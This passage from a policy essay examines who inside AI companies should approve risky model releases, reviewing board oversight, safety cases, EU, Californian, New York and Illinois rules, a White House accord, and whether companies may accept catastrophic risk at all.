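Sharma wants any bypass of a safeguard referred promptly to a board committee, with clear penalties for unauthorized overrides. Somebody must also be able to enforce the rules against the company. He points out that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. The trustees and founders have separate rights, but ordinary investors would depend on those two groups to act.

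### Objections to adding more approvers

Extra approvals can cause dangerous delays. If an engineer discovers a way around a filter, the company should not wait for a committee before fixing it. The rules can prevent such delays by requiring senior approval only for decisions that increase risk. Anyone on duty could tighten a filter or switch off a model, but only the budget holder could agree to loosen the filter again. However, it is not always obvious whether a change increases risk. For example, switching off a model that hospitals use to defend against cyberattacks could cause harm.

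Directors may also lack the technical knowledge to judge what they are approving. Walker advised banks to delay or abandon a product that the board could not understand. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out every leading AI model, since even the developers do not fully understand how their models work. A board can appoint directors with technical expertise, hire its own advisers and ask what evidence would change the safety team's mind, but it will still often have to choose between trusting the staff and refusing approval without being able to explain why. Refusing may be reasonable when the risk is catastrophic, but a board that did so regularly would probably soon lose its chief executive and its investors.

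Any approval procedure can become box-ticking, and each extra signer may make the others less careful. Ziosi and colleagues raise a related concern about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A long and well-organized safety case may create false confidence, because it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A few approvers who must each write down their own reasons are probably better than a dozen who sign the same document.

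Developers' most common objection is that caution would let less careful rivals get ahead. This argument is weaker than it sounds for any single release, because competitors seem more likely to speed up than to give up when another company releases first. Suppose a careful company's model would add a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, and a rival's equally useful model would add a one in 1,000 risk. If an early release by the careful company would persuade the rival to abandon its model, a three-month delay makes the public less safe. If the rival will release its model anyway, the careful company's early release only adds to the risk.

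The argument against always waiting is stronger over several years, because a company that always waits may lose the money and staff it needs for safety research. Careless companies can make the same argument, though, since few of them think they are careless. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the problem, and only governments can make one.

### What the law requires

Most of the new laws require developers to disclose how they make decisions, instead of regulating who makes them.

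The European Union has gone furthest on internal roles. *The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth commitment covers four duties: overseeing how the company handles catastrophic and other large-scale risks, owning those risks, monitoring the owners, and giving the board or a similar body assurance that the process works. The Code suggests giving oversight to a board committee, ownership to the executives who run research and products, and monitoring to an executive who runs neither. This is essentially the three lines model. A chief science officer like the one Anthropic chose as its Responsible Scaling Officer would not fit the monitoring job well, though a company could give that job to someone else.

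Developers that sign the Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and choose who applies them. They should go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, must report their reasons for proceeding. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls. A recall lets an outside body reverse a company's decision, but it is of little use once people have downloaded the model.

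California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and what governance practices they use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. A company could comply by publishing a rule that its chief executive decides everything. One provision does affect power inside the company, by giving directors a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive. Large developers must give staff a way to report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

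The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, with an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator.

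Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer's published framework must cover internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements for that framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with the other laws' reliance on developers' own reports.

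The audit requirement covers authority in more depth than any provision of the other state laws. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment" of senior staff. An auditor could therefore report that a developer has appointed a safety officer without giving them the power to stop anything. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and that payment cannot depend on the result.

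But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the same job next year. The audit also tests compliance, so a company that openly allows its chief executive to accept a one in 100 risk might pass. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law (Wilson Sonsini). The three states' laws mainly require disclosure, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three.

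### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that each company is to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive their reports.

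In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

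The accord resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor in the third line. It could make a difference at companies without an independent board committee, and a team with a duty to get problems fixed might gain real influence if the company treated an unfixed problem as a reason not to release. But none of the four layers includes an express power to refuse a release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. A board with legal authority over releases would be a much larger change than anything in the accord.

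| Rules | What developers disclose | What they must arrange internally |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Their framework and their reasons for going ahead, to regulators | Separate roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance |
| California and New York | Their framework and serious incidents | Governance practices of their own design and, in California, a channel from worried staff to directors |
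| Illinois, from 2028 | The same, plus audit results | A yearly outside audit that covers the powers of senior staff |
| White House accord | Little beyond a plan for technical controls | A monitoring team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee |

None of these sets a numerical limit on catastrophic risk or names the person who may accept it.

### Whether a company may accept these risks at all

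Every arrangement so far is based on the assumption that a company may accept a risk of mass death on the public's behalf if it follows a good enough procedure. Some people think instead that nobody inside the company has the right to make this decision, however independent or well informed.

The objection applies even when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. In the biological weapon example, a one in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is $130 million in expected damage, using the transport officials' figure. A model that earns $15 million a day would earn more than that in nine days. A company that honestly weighed the costs and benefits to society might therefore approve the release. But its customers and shareholders would get most of the benefit, and the people who might die never agreed to take the risk. Similarly, a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation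 is very likely to help.

Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one reason an organization might treat a risk as acceptable. No developer can ask everyone on Earth, so the nearest substitute is a public authority that voters can replace. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI. Until regulators set that tolerance through a democratic process, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

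AI developers currently choose their own risk limits, measure their own risk and decide whether the result is good enough. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that every industry puts strangers at risk, and that carmakers do not ask pedestrians for permission. But carmakers sell cars under safety rules made by governments. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public of less than one in a million as "broadly acceptable". The company that runs the plant does not choose that figure.

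A more practical reply is that governments have not set a limit, and somebody has to decide in the meantime. If no company may accept any risk of catastrophe, none may release a capable model, because the risk is never zero. Some critics would welcome that result. Others would have to say how much risk is tolerable, and the dispute would then be about the limit and who sets it. Withholding a useful model also harms people without their consent, such as patients who would have benefited from a medicine it helped to discover.

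It is also unclear how much risk the public would accept. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Those answers suggest many people do not trust the companies to decide, but they do not show whether people would accept a risk of one in 10,000 or one in a million. An American regulator would not represent everyone at risk either, since a disease released in one country would spread to others.

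The objection is strongest against letting a company set its own limit. Deciding how many deaths to risk is a political judgment that technical knowledge does not qualify anyone to make. Judging whether a particular model is within the limit does require detailed technical knowledge, which regulators mostly lack. A government could therefore set a limit for the whole industry well before it can judge each release itself.
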